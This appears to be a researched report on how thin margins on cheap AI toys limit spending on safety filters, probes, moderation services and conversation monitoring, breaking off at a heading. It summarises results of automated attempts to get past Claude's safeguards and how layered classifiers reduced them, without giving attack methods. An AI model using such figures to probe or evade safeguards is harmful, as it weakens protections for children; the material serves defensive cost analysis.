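# How thin margins on cheap AI devices affect spending on safety

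## How a cheap AI device works and where its price goes

AI devices are household products, such as talking toys, smart speakers and cameras, that connect to an artificial intelligence model and respond to what people say or do near them. Most cheap ones send sound over the internet to a large language model that runs elsewhere, then play back its reply. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Talking toys are the newest large group of AI devices. China's industry ministry put the country's AI toy market at 24.6 billion yuan (about $3.5 billion) in 2024 and expected it to reach 29 billion yuan in 2025, according to *China's Booming AI Toy Industry Faces Shakeout Soon, Experts Predict* (Zhang, 2025).

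A model that talks freely with a child can say harmful things, and the company behind it can collect private information. Preventing this takes filters, monitoring, human review, testing and later updates, and their combined cost is the safety overhead. The seller of a device priced under $100 has to pay that cost from what is left after the parts suppliers, the model provider and the shop take their share.

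### From the microphone to the cloud and back

吴 (2026) traced that money through the supply chain in *实地调研｜深圳，把算力塞进AI玩具里*, a report for the Chinese business magazine *Caijing* that involved visiting toy suppliers in Shenzhen in June 2026. The cheapest toys there sell for under 100 yuan (about $14), mid-range ones for 300 to 400 yuan, and the most expensive for 1,000 yuan or more.

When a child asks a plush rabbit what the weather is like, a microphone picks up the sound and a small control chip passes it to a wireless module, which sends it over the 4G mobile network or Wi-Fi to a data centre. Software there turns the speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and the answer is sent back to the toy's speaker. This takes about a second. *“粤”上新台阶丨AI回答得太快 居然也是个“bug”？* (刘, 朱 and 刘, 2026) describes a toymaker in Dongguan, near Shenzhen, whose customers complained that the toy answered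 their children too quickly. Its engineers settled on a delay of 1 to 1.2 seconds.

A different company handles nearly every step. Taixin Semiconductor designs control chips, five millimetres square, which Chinese factories make with old, cheap processes. It ships up to a million a year for AI toys. Lierda, which makes wireless modules for household and industrial equipment, shipped around 500,000 modules to toymakers in 2025. Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, runs the model in its cloud. 吴 found that Taixin and Lierda preload Baidu's connecting software in some of their products, so a toymaker who buys the chip or the module gets a working link to ERNIE Character, a model Baidu built for role-play.

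The device brand puts its name on the toy and chooses the AI model, the character and the guardrails. A contract manufacturer may build the toy for the brand, and an online marketplace such as Taobao or JD.com, or an electronics market, sells it. One company can have several of these roles. For example, Huawei supplied both the AI model and the shops for a toy it designed with the start-up Robopoet, according to Caixin's *China's AI Toy Story* (2026).

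Ready-made parts make it easy to start selling AI devices, even for a seller who knows nothing about language models. Lierda's Fan Yuanhang said it takes one day to make a prototype, five to make a sample and fifteen to reach mass production. Zhang quotes a shop assistant in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market who said that a chip module, some sensors and batteries are enough to turn an ordinary plush toy into an AI toy.

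### What the safety layers are

Guardrails are the instructions, training and filters that limit what a device will say. Someone writes the instructions once, but the model processes them again with every question, which adds a little to the cost of each exchange.

A filter is usually a classifier, a model that judges whether to block a request or a reply, and it runs on every exchange. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the main model's internal signals instead of its text, which makes it cheaper to run, but only a company with access to those signals can use one. Monitoring means watching conversations in use for signs of harm or failure, beyond blocking single replies. In human review, people read or hear the conversations that monitoring has flagged and decide what to do about them. These are mainly variable costs, which rise with each device or conversation.

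Red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave before users do, is mostly a fixed cost, because one round costs the same whether the brand sells a thousand toys or a million. The cost of updates is also mostly fixed, since engineers write each one once, though sending it to every toy uses some mobile data. The maker keeps paying for updates through the support period, the time after sale during which it supplies security updates. The Dongguan company in the report by 刘 and colleagues updates its system every month, including on toys already in people's homes. Its head, Chen Minghuan, counts this back-end control as an operating cost but gave no figure for it.

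A traditional toymaker has no such costs. It spends nothing more on a plush rabbit once the toy has passed its factory inspection and left the shop.

### The parts list, and what the tokens cost

吴 lists four purchases that make a plush toy talk. The control chip costs under 10 yuan (Taixin's chief executive put his at less than a dollar) and the 4G module under 14. The speaker, battery and circuit board together cost 20-odd yuan. A prepaid licence for Baidu's model costs just under 20 yuan per device, as much as any piece of hardware on the list.

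The licence turns the running cost of the AI model into a fixed cost for each toy. AI companies normally bill by the token, a unit of text roughly equal to a word or part of one, and a toymaker cannot predict how many tokens a child will use. Baidu's Zhang Dongjin said that a fixed allowance for each toy lets hardware makers include the model in the bill of materials, which lists the cost of everything that goes into one device. The list has no line for filters, monitoring or review. Baidu's software also links the toy to services for children's content, so the 20 yuan may cover some filtering. The brand has to buy or build any other safety measures.

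Baidu lists one of its role-playing models at 0.3 yuan per million input tokens and 0.6 yuan per million output tokens. At those prices, 吴 estimates that the 20 yuan licence covers more than 40 million tokens. If each question and answer takes 100 tokens, that is over 400,000 exchanges, or eight hours of talk a day for nearly 300 days.

The assumption of 100 tokens is probably much too low. To stay in character and remember what the child said earlier, a model has to process its instructions and part of the conversation again each time, which adds to the input tokens. On the same visit, a toy company that uses Doubao, the model of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told 吴 that it spends 6 to 10 yuan per toy per year on tokens across 10,000 toys, while use is still low. At Baidu's prices, that would buy 13 to 22 million tokens per toy. If an exchange took only 100 tokens, the average toy would be holding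 several hundred exchanges a day. This company may pay more for Doubao than Baidu's customers pay for ERNIE, but it seems likelier that a real exchange uses many times 100 tokens.

Even at 1,000 tokens an exchange, Baidu's licence would last around 240 hours of conversation, which is more than children will ever have with most of these toys. 吴 learned that children typically use a toy in this price range heavily for less than two months.

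The company with the Doubao toys includes three years of expected token costs in the price of each toy instead of selling a licence or subscription, because Chinese buyers are not used to paying for software by the year. At 6 to 10 yuan a year, these costs total 18 to 30 yuan. The amount is therefore roughly the same for two suppliers with different models and billing, at about 20 yuan a toy.

### What is left of 99 yuan

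The money that remains on one device is its unit margin:

unit margin = price − parts − sales fees − returns − running costs

This is the money left before subtracting company overheads such as salaries, rent, design and advertising. It differs from the gross margin, which is the share of the selling price left after subtracting only the direct cost of making the device, not sales fees, returns or running costs. No maker of a 99-yuan toy has published this calculation, so the one below combines the Shenzhen prices with assumptions for a brand that sells directly to buyers through an online marketplace.

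| Item | Yuan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price | 99 | 吴: cheapest toys sell for under 100 |
| Control chip | −7 | 吴: under one dollar |
| 4G module | −13 | 吴: under 14 |
| Speaker, battery, circuit board | −22 | 吴: "20-odd" |
| Prepaid model licence | −20 | 吴: about 20 |
| Plush body, assembly, packaging | −10 | Assumption |
| Marketplace fees and delivery | −10 | Assumption: about a tenth of the price |
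| Mobile data, servers, support, updates | −5 | Assumption: for the toy's whole life |
| Left before returns | 12 | |
| Returns, at 20 percent | −7.5 | Rate from sellers; 30 yuan lost per return is an assumption |
| Unit margin | 4.5 | |

Four and a half yuan is about 64 US cents. An error of five yuan in any of the table's assumed figures would wipe that out or double it. If the module costs 14 yuan and the speaker, battery and board cost 25, only about half a yuan remains. But manufacturers sometimes build the control chip into the module, and if the module's price already includes it, the seller gains 7 yuan. The table also omits value-added tax, which would leave the seller with less.

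The seller has to recover the cost of returned toys from the toys that buyers keep. If a share *r* of buyers return the toy and each return costs the seller *L* yuan, this adds *r*/(1 − *r*) × *L* yuan to the cost of each toy kept. In the table, *L* is 30 yuan, made up of 10 for delivery and repacking and 20 for a licence that the first buyer has already activated. At a return rate of 20 percent, the added cost is a quarter of 30, or 7.5 yuan per toy kept.

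The return rate varies widely. A Taobao shop owner told Zhang that buyers at first sent back as many as 40 percent of AI toys, and later just under 20 percent. Online complaints were about toys that repeated the same stories or lacked the advertised long-term memory. For each unit that isn't returned, the 99-yuan toy loses 8 yuan at a 40 percent return rate and earns about 9 yuan at 8 percent, the lowest rate any seller has reported. These figures hold only if the seller can resell returned toys as new. A seller who has to scrap them loses about 80 yuan per return, so even a 20 percent return rate turns the margin into a loss.

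Based on the table, spending one extra yuan per toy on safety would take about 1 percent of the price and more than a fifth of the unit margin. A brand that sells 10,000 of these toys earns about 45,000 yuan ($6,400), which has to cover staff, rent and any testing. A brand that sells 300,000 can spread the cost of the same test over thirty times as many toys.

### Prepaid use against subscriptions

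When a brand sells a toy once and pays for every later conversation itself, it profits most from toys that go unused. The company that sets aside three years of tokens keeps most of that reserve if the child loses interest after two months. Buyers who talk to the toy constantly reduce the profit. Robopoet, the start-up behind a plush pendant called Fuzozo, has found a user in her early twenties who talks to it for six to ten hours a day, and the number of heavy users is growing. At Baidu's prices, eight hours a day at three exchanges a minute and 1,000 tokens an exchange would cost between 160 and 240 yuan a year, which is more than the price of a cheap toy. The 20-yuan licence would run out in about a month.

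Filters and monitoring also run on every exchange, so their cost rises with use. If the device is sold for a one-off price, the seller has already lost money on the users who most need monitoring.

A subscription can cover the costs of running a device after it is sold. Robopoet's founder, Sun Zhaozhi, said in an interview for 虎嗅网's *399元的毛绒挂件，正在验证一门“Token情绪生意”* (2026) that the margin on the company's hardware covers the hardware, while subscriptions and paid extras cover tokens, cloud services and the real-time voice connection. Its plush pendant, Fuzozo, costs 399 yuan (about $56) and has sold 200,000 to 300,000 units. Buyers return 8 percent of them, compared with the more than 20 percent that is common for AI hardware. Sun described model fees as a small part of total costs. The system uses a cheap role-playing model for everyday chat and expensive models for rare tasks, such as deciding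 how the toy's personality should develop. Its memory software selects what is worth recalling so that the model does not reread everything. Sun said that Fuzozo, taken alone, is profitable.

A subscription brings in revenue from long use, so the company can afford to support it. It also gives the company a reason to keep people talking. Sun said he puts how long users stay and how much they talk each day ahead of price when he picks models. He also planned to switch on an anti-addiction system in July 2026.

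Toys for Western buyers more often carry a monthly fee. *AI Teddy Bears*, a forum post about eight toys from five makers, lists six with subscriptions: four at $99 plus $4.90 a month, one at $99 plus $8.25, and the Miko 3 at $183 plus $15. The post estimates that a toymaker could earn around $1,200 per child from a fee of $60 a year, but this assumes that the family pays forever. If Western children tire of their toys as quickly as Chinese children do, a family might pay for two or three months, and the brand would collect $10 or $15 at that rate.

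The cheapest toy on that list, the $70 Witpaw, has no subscription. The post's explanations range from cross-subsidy by Chinese customers to, half-jokingly, the sale of the user's data. The maker may instead set aside part of the sale price, since token prices in Shenzhen suggest that a few dollars can pay for a few months of talk. Witpaw may cost more to run than that, since the post took its model to be OpenAI's GPT-4o and the toy also copies voices. Running costs also rise outside China, where, according to Caixin, exporters pay a burdensome amount for mobile data and depend on foreign models.

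Sellers can also earn money after the sale. 刘 and colleagues report that a Shenzhen platform charges 19.9 yuan to create a new voice for a toy. One purchase brings in more than four times the unit margin in the table, before subtracting the cost of making the voice.

### Who has the thin margin, and who sets the guardrails

Contract manufacturers are estimated to earn a gross margin below 10 percent and brands 50 to 65 percent, but no company accounts support these estimates. *AI玩具跻身新潮年货 11只概念股业绩报喜* (梁, 2026) quotes analysts at a Chinese market research firm who put the margin at 70 to 80 percent for AI toys and 20 to 30 percent for traditional ones. Sun, the only founder to discuss Fuzozo's books in public, said only that his gross margin was much better in 2026 than in 2025. He credited overseas sales, which earn more, and a shift from dealers to direct sales.

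The analysts' gross margin of 70 percent cannot be right for the cheapest toys. To earn that on a 99-yuan toy, the brand would have to make it for under 30 yuan, but the chip, module and licence alone cost about 40. The toy in the table has a gross margin of 27 percent, about the same as an ordinary plush animal's.

A more expensive toy can leave the brand much more money. Suppose a 399-yuan toy costs 144 yuan to make, twice as much as the 99-yuan one. Its gross margin is then 64 percent. If fees take a tenth of the price and 20 percent of toys are returned at a cost of 50 yuan each, the brand keeps about 200 yuan ($28) per toy, over forty times the 64 cents it keeps on the cheaper one. A brand that sells through dealers would give up a good part of this. Both toys still sell for well under $100, but a brand that keeps $28 per toy can't claim, as one that keeps 64 cents can, that it has no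 money for a filter.

So two groups have thin margins: the sellers of the very cheapest toys and, if the estimates are roughly right, the contract manufacturers. A contract manufacturer builds what the brand orders. It may have good reason to save on plush and solder, but the brand writes the instructions for the toy's AI model and chooses its filters, within limits set by the model developer. The developer can enforce those limits. According to Caixin, OpenAI suspended a toymaker's access to its models in November 2025, after a US consumer group reported unsafe content from AI toys.

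At the bottom of the market, a stallholder or small factory picks a plush rabbit, fits a ready-made module into it and takes whatever guardrails came with the module. In practice, the company that supplied the model, such as Baidu, decides how the toy behaves. This could benefit the child, because a large cloud company can build one good set of filters and spread the cost over millions of toys. But nobody has adapted the guardrails to the particular toy or the child's age.

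A buyer of Baidu's 20-yuan licence gets a software kit, but customers who pay more get more help. Zaizai, a companion robot from the Shenzhen start-up Karuisong, sells for 800 to 1,000 yuan. 吴 reports that Baidu assigned its own engineers to work with the brand on the robot's character, memory and emotional responses, and on the wording of its instructions.

Small size is a separate problem from low price. According to *AI Teddy Bears*, Curio and Folotoy, two makers of $99 toys, have two to ten employees each. A company that small may have nobody whose job is safety, even if it makes a comfortable margin on each toy. Luke Lin, who runs Lockin, told Zhang that cloud computing, content moderation and privacy compliance were cutting into the profits of manufacturers who wanted to build good products, and that he expected many of them to fail in 2026. This is one executive's account, and he gave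 no amounts.

### Televisions and phones

Some companies deliberately sell hardware at or below cost. One is Roku, an American company whose software runs on televisions and streaming sticks. Roku (2026) told shareholders that its platform business, mainly advertising and subscriptions, took in $1.22 billion in the second quarter of 2026 at a gross margin of 53 percent. Its devices brought in $133.7 million. They made a gross profit of $26.9 million, according to TheWrap's *Roku Q2 Profit Jumps 1,464% With Fox Acquisition Looming* (2026), but only with the help of an import tariff refund. PPC Land's *Roku ad prices drop 12 as impressions jump 40 in Q2* reports that the device business had a negative margin for several quarters before that. Rijo's *Roku ad revenue gains 23% to $727m as average impression price drops* (2026) reports that advertising alone earned a gross margin of 63.2 percent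 on revenue of $727.4 million in the third quarter.

Roku had more than 100 million users when it last published a number (The Desk, 2026). Its platform's gross profit of $646.8 million in the second quarter therefore comes to at most $6.50 per user. Roku earns a profit like this every quarter, while the maker of a 99-yuan toy gets its 64 cents only once. So a negative margin on a device is a poor guide to what a company can spend on maintaining it. Roku has the income to maintain old devices and a motive to do so, because a television that stops working shows no advertisements. Few parents would accept advertising from a toy, so toymakers have to rely on subscriptions and extras.

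Cheap phones show what happens when costs jump and no such income exists. From late 2025, the companies that build AI data centres bought so much memory that it became scarce for everyone else. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) puts the rise in memory costs at over 300 percent in a year. Estimates of memory's share of the bill of materials differ with the price band and the quarter, but all are high:

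- over 65 percent for low-end phones, in a July estimate by Popal, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 6.7% in Q2 2026*
- 59 percent for phones under $400 in the first quarter, in figures from the research firm Omdia that Rao (2026), in *Thanks, AI companies*, reports
- 54 percent for low-end phones in the third quarter, up from 20 percent a year earlier, in figures from the research firm Counterpoint that 황 (2026), in *메모리값 급등에 저가폰 부품원가 비중 54%⋯1년 새 2.7배 ↑*, reports

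Makers of phones under $100, who already had what IDC calls "razor-thin margins", largely gave up on them. Shipments in that bracket fell by almost 60 percent in the second quarter from a year earlier. 권 (2026) reports in *메모리값 상승에 저가폰 '직격탄'…2030년 출하량 40%↓* that even a company as large as Samsung lost 0.7 trillion won in its mobile and network business that quarter. Parts make up so much of a cheap phone's price, 권 explains, that its maker can hardly pass on a rise in their cost. To save money, some smaller companies were considering recycled or lower-specification memory, according to 황.

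AI toys have been less affected by this because the model and its memory are in a data centre, and the toy needs little more than a radio and a speaker. The control chip still cost under a dollar in Shenzhen in June 2026, well into the shortage. Toys that do more of the processing themselves would be more exposed. Sun's company is studying designs in which the toy itself processes some speech, so that a child's raw recordings don't have to leave the house. Such a toy needs memory, and IDC expects memory prices to keep rising until at least 2028.

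## What automatic filters cost per conversation

Some automatic filters would cost more over a toy's life than the 4.5 yuan that the seller of a 99-yuan toy has left, while others would cost a small fraction of that. The cost depends mainly on who runs the filter and how much of the conversation it has to read.

### How a classifier screens a conversation

A classifier scores a piece of text, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to contain something forbidden. If the score is above a threshold set by whoever runs the classifier, the software blocks the text or has the toy change the subject. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. One check can run on the child's request before the main model answers, and another on the reply before the speaker plays it.

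Most classifiers of this kind are small language models, so they also cost money for every token. Their cost relative to the main model is:

filter's share = (tokens the filter reads × its price per token) ÷ (tokens the main model handles × its price per token)

If the filter and the main model process the same text, the filter's cost as a share of the main model's depends only on the ratio of their prices. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic put the extra cost at about 25 percent when the company's small Claude 3.5 Haiku model screens text for its larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

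This share grows as the main model gets cheaper. In August 2026 the cheapest model on Amazon's cloud service cost $0.035 per million input tokens, according to CloudZero, a company that manages cloud spending. A filter at that price would add 0.35 percent to the cost of reading text with Claude Fable 5, which costs $10 per million tokens, and 1.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs $3. It would add around 80 percent with Baidu's role-playing model, which costs 0.3 yuan, or about 4 cents, per million. The increase is so large because toys already use models so cheap that almost no cheaper model exists to filter their text.

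A brand can lower the filter's added cost by giving it less text to process. A filter may need only the latest question and answer, while the main model processes its instructions and part of the chat again at every turn. If the main model handles 1,000 tokens per exchange and the filter processes only 100 of them, the extra cost drops from 80 percent to 8 percent. However, the filter then can't detect anything whose meaning depends on earlier messages.

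### Anthropic's classifiers and the probe

The best published figures on filter costs come from Anthropic's own products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with two classifiers, one for requests and one for replies. Anthropic's engineers wrote a "constitution" listing the kinds of content to allow and forbid, had Claude generate many examples of each, and trained both classifiers on them. In an automated test with 10,000 attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7 percent more compute than running it alone. They also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percent, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

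The January 2026 version does the same job for about 1/28 of the cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the three steps that led to this reduction. The first replaced the separate checks with one classifier that reads the request and the reply together, because some replies look harmless without the question. This caught more but raised the cost by 50%.

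Next they put a smaller classifier in front. It screened everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to the larger one. The cost of such a two-stage filter is:

total cost = first stage + share passed on × second stage

The first stage cost about a third as much per conversation as the second, larger classifier, which ran on only 10 percent of conversations. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 43 percent of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that total, so it was the obvious part to replace.

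They replaced it with a probe. As a language model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose its next word and then throws away. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are the weights and offset that the probe learned in training, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. During training, the engineers averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that a single odd word would not set off an alarm. They calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

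Anthropic ran the finished system alongside real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe read everything and passed 5.5 percent of it to a full classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal. Testers meanwhile tried to break each version:

| System | Compute, relative to the first system | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 18.7 |
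| One classifier for both together | 150% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, large one second | 27.8% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, classifier second | 3.5% | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the last system adds roughly 1 percent to the main model's compute. This fits the table, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is 0.8 percent.

These filters only block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which very few people ask for. They do not screen for conversations that are unsuitable for children. Anthropic also calculated the 1 percent for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large model, and the same filter would add a larger percentage to a small one.

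Developers can adapt the method to other subjects by writing a different constitution. A filter for a toy would need to handle knives, matches, sex, frightening stories and requests to keep secrets from parents. Children bring up these things far more often than adults ask about nerve gas, and the line between a good answer and a bad one is less clear, so the probe would probably pass on much more than 5.5 percent. If it passed 30 percent to a classifier that costs a quarter as much as the main model, the filter would add about 7.6 percent to the cost.

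### What this adds to the price of a toy

One Shenzhen toymaker sets aside 18 to 30 yuan per toy for three years of tokens. Anthropic's first system would add 4.3 to 7.1 yuan to that, and its second would add 0.18 to 0.30. The seller of a 99-yuan toy has 4.5 yuan left, so the first system would take nearly all of it or more than all of it, while the second would take 4 to 7 percent. A children's filter that forwarded 30 percent of exchanges would add 1.4 to 2.3 yuan.

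All three estimates assume that the filter gets cheaper as the main model does. This is true of a probe, because its cost depends on the size of the model it sits in. A separate classifier has its own price, so the 23.7 percent estimate is probably too low for a main model as cheap as Baidu's.

Wrongly blocked replies also cost the seller money. A child who talks to a toy for half an hour a day, at three exchanges a minute, has 5,400 exchanges in two months. If 0.38 percent of them end in a needless refusal, the child gets about twenty refusals, compared with three at 0.05 percent. Twenty refusals in two months may not bother anyone, but a cruder filter could make the toy seem stupid, and buyers already return a fifth of AI toys. A rise in the return rate from 20 to 21 percent would cost the seller of the 99-yuan toy almost half a yuan for each toy kept, which is more than the newer filter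 costs to run.

### Who can use a probe

When a brand rents a model, the activations stay on the provider's servers, so a brand using ERNIE or Doubao would have to wait for Baidu or ByteDance to attach a probe.

The brand can instead run a separate classifier, and Anthropic's earlier tests show how much more it would pay. The team trained classifiers of four sizes that cost 25, 9, 2 and 0.6 percent as much to run as the main model. The larger ones were generally better at spotting requests for help with biological weapons. A probe, at an assumed 0.1 percent, did better than the 2 percent classifier and worse than the 9 percent one. A brand without access to the activations would therefore pay 20 to 90 times as much for a filter of similar quality. The probe's cost is illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its model details confidential. Also, nobody in these tests was trying to fool the probe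 in particular.

The company that hosts the model is often neither the brand nor the model developer. *全球AI玩具的“大脑”为何长在汕头？* (潘, 2026) describes a platform that the state-owned phone company China Mobile runs for toymakers in Shantou, the centre of China's toy industry. The platform supplies the circuit board, mobile connection and computing power, and a manufacturer with no technical knowledge can set up a toy's personality in under an hour. More than 100,000 of its boards have gone into use. An executive at one customer, which exports toys to the United Arab Emirates, said that open models running on computers in Shantou suit toys with modest demands. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so whoever hosts the model can read its activations. The operator of a platform like this could train one probe and run it for every toy, at almost no extra cost per conversation.

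The module maker Lierda described a deal with Baidu at about 10 yuan per device with no limit on tokens, instead of the 20-yuan licence with a fixed allowance, according to 雷峰网's *不到40元，深圳公司把大模型塞进毛绒玩具*. On those terms, Baidu pays for every extra token, including those a filter uses, out of a sum it has already received. Baidu may therefore have its own reason to want the cheapest filter that works, and because it hosts the model, it can use a probe.

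### Renting a filter

A brand that can't attach a probe and doesn't want to run a classifier can send its conversations to a moderation service. Prices range from nothing to several times the cost of the conversation.

OpenAI offers a free automatic filter. A developer sends text or images and gets back scores for 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illegal acts. The filter doesn't accept sound, but a toy that turns speech into text for its language model can send the same text to the filter. Since the filter is free, a thin margin doesn't justify leaving it out. A brand can also get the scores in the same request as a reply from one of OpenAI's models.

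The free filter is designed for general use and is more accurate in some categories than in others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports scores that combine how much harmful text the filter finds with how often its alarms are right, where 1 is perfect. In tests from September 2024, the filter scored 0.95 on sexual content, 0.87 on violence and 0.67 on instructions for self-harm. None of its 13 categories covers whether a subject is suitable for a five-year-old, and the sexual content category excludes sex education. OpenAI also limits how many requests a customer can send, which could matter to a brand with hundreds of thousands of toys.

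In December 2024, Amazon cut the price of its filters by 80 percent, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). One unit holds up to 1,000 characters. A child's 40-character question would count as a whole unit, and so would the toy's answer. For another $0.15 per 1,000 units, a customer can block topics it chooses, which a toymaker would need for subjects like matches. The filters also work with other companies' models. On Amazon's separate European cloud, the basic filter costs about €0.26 per 1,000 units, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*.

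Microsoft gives each customer 5,000 free text records a month, and a record holds up to 1,000 characters. One child who talks to a toy for half an hour a day would use up the free records before the end of the month, so they are enough for a developer to try out the service but not to sell toys with it.

The table shows the cost of checking every question and every answer separately over the same two months, which amount to 30 hours of talk. Baidu's model would cost about 1.7 yuan for these conversations, assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange.

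| Service | Price | Cost for 30 hours of talk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Free, with a rate limit | 0 |
| LLM Gateway moderation | $0.00001 per request | 0.8 yuan |
| Amazon content filter | $0.15 per 1,000 units | 11 yuan |
| Amazon content filter and forbidden topics | $0.30 per 1,000 units | 23 yuan |

The basic Amazon filter costs more than six times as much as the conversation it checks, and more than twice what the seller has left on a 99-yuan toy. A brand that sends each question and answer together as one text pays half as much, but it can no longer stop a bad request before the model answers. The seller of a 399-yuan toy with a unit margin of about 200 yuan can afford even the option in the last row. Luke Lin, the toy executive who complained that content moderation eats into profits, was right about brands that sell cheap toys and pay prices like Amazon's. He also told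 证券时报 that many sellers put the same stock model into different plush shells and share one library of voices. Those sellers could also share a filter.

Free moderation services can start charging. LLM Gateway, which passes its customers' requests on to AI models, charged nothing for moderation until August 2026. Its *Moderations Pricing From August 7* attributes the new fee to the routing and record-keeping that every request needs. From that date, moderation stopped working for customers with no credit in their accounts. A toymaker that forgot to pay could have lost its filter while its toys kept talking, if they used a model from another provider. OpenAI's service can also fail, returning an error instead of a score. The toymaker has to decide beforehand whether the toy should then stay silent or speak unchecked. Neither choice costs anything to run, but a company with no one responsible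 for safety may never decide.

Filters can also slow a toy down. Baidu aims for an answer within about 1.3 seconds, and people lose patience after two, according to 雷峰网. A filter can check the question while the main model starts its answer, so this check need not add any delay. Checking the answer is harder, because when a toy plays its reply as the model writes it, OpenAI's built-in scores arrive only after the last word. The brand can hold back the whole reply until it has been checked, or send each sentence to a filter separately. With Amazon's minimum charge, checking a three-sentence answer one sentence at a time costs three times as much as checking it all at once.

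### Long conversations and monitoring

A filter that judges one exchange at a time misses harm that builds up slowly, such as when a child sounds a little more unhappy each day. AI models also tend to follow their guardrails less reliably as a chat goes on. To catch either problem, a filter has to read more of the conversation, and the cost depends on how often it rereads the text.

Take a chat of 60 turns, in which each question and answer together come to 100 tokens. At three turns a minute it lasts 20 minutes. A filter that reads every turn once processes 6,000 tokens. If it goes back to the beginning at every turn, it reads 100 tokens the first time, 200 the second and 6,000 the last:

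100 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) = 100 × (60 × 61) ÷ 2 = 183,000 tokens

At 0.3 yuan per million tokens, one such chat costs 0.055 yuan. One chat a day costs about 20 yuan a year, as much as Baidu's licence. The same applies to a main model that rereads the whole chat at every turn, which Robopoet's memory software avoids.

The cost grows with the square of the conversation's length. 吴 reports that a tester talked to the companion robot Zaizai for an hour and a half without stopping. A chat of that length is four and a half times as long as the one above and would cost twenty times as much to reread in full, or 1.1 yuan. But the Baidu model with the 0.3-yuan price can hold only about 8,000 tokens at once, judging by the "8k" in its name. This limit halves the cost of the long chat, but by the end, the first hour no longer fits in the model or in any filter with the same limit.

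Several cheaper arrangements exist. Many AI companies store the part of a text that their model has already processed and charge less when it comes up again. This is called caching, and on Amazon's cloud it saves up to 90 percent, according to CloudZero. Work that can wait gets a 50 percent discount there. Applied to the 60-turn chat at Baidu's price, these discounts give the following costs:

| What the filter reads | Tokens per chat | Yuan per year, with one chat a day |
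|---|---|---|
| Whole chat so far, at every turn | 183,000 | 20 |
| The same, with 90% off repeated text | 183,000 | 2.6 |
| Last five turns, at every turn | 29,000 | 3.2 |
| Each turn once | 6,000 | 0.7 |
| Whole chat once, overnight at half price | 6,000 | 0.3 |

The last row is the cheapest form of automated monitoring. It can't stop a bad reply, but it checks whole conversations and can pass worrying ones to a person. For 10,000 toys in daily use, it would cost about 3,300 yuan ($470) a year, plus a little for the instructions that tell the model what to look for. Checking a week of chats together could show how a child's mood changes over several days, for the same number of tokens.

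Some monitoring needs no language model. The server that handles a toy's conversations records when each one starts and ends, so software can count how many hours a day someone talks and act on that number at almost no cost. This would be enough to find Fuzozo's heaviest users.

A probe avoids most of the cost of rereading because it uses activations that the main model already produces. It can still miss dangerous lines in a long text. In Anthropic's tests, a probe that averaged its readings over the whole text did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because the many harmless lines outweighed the few dangerous ones. A probe that used the highest value of a running average did much better.

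### Filters inside the toy

Some makers hope to run the language model on the toy itself, which would end their token bills, but most can't yet. Taixin's chief executive, Tang Zhenzhong, told 雷峰网 that a device drawing more than five watts is no longer easy to carry around. A model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, needs too much storage and power for a battery-powered toy. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it takes up 3.5 gigabytes.

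On a toy that runs its own model, a filter uses memory and battery power instead of adding token charges. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, would need another half a gigabyte of memory, which is now scarce and expensive. It would also have to run on the same small processor as the main model, so the toy would answer more slowly or need charging more often. The maker pays for the extra memory in every unit it builds, including those that children stop using after two weeks.

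A probe would fit easily, since one that reads every layer of the model in Anthropic's calculation has about 188,000 weights, which take up less than half a megabyte. A brand that puts an open model on its toy also has access to the model's activations, which it lacks when it rents a model in the cloud. It would still need training examples and someone who knows how to train a probe.

Compression stores the model's numbers less precisely, which can change its answers. The compressed copy may not refuse everything the original refused, so a brand has to repeat its safety tests on the version it sells.

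If conversations never leave the toy, the maker has no logs. This is good for privacy, but it rules out the cheap overnight monitoring described above, and the maker may learn of a failure only when a parent complains. Robopoet is studying a mix of device and cloud processing, which it hopes will reduce delays and keep the toy working without a connection, according to 虎嗅网. A mixed design could also filter conversations on the toy and upload only flagged exchanges, but the maker would then have no record of what the filter missed.

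Small models are getting better quickly. Tang expects the number of parameters needed for a given ability to halve each year, and toys to work without the cloud in three to five years. If the number halves each year, a model with 1 billion parameters would match today's 7-billion-parameter models in almost three years, though 雷峰网 estimates one or two from the same trend. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the best models anywhere, but such a card uses far more than five watts.

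### How fast the costs are falling

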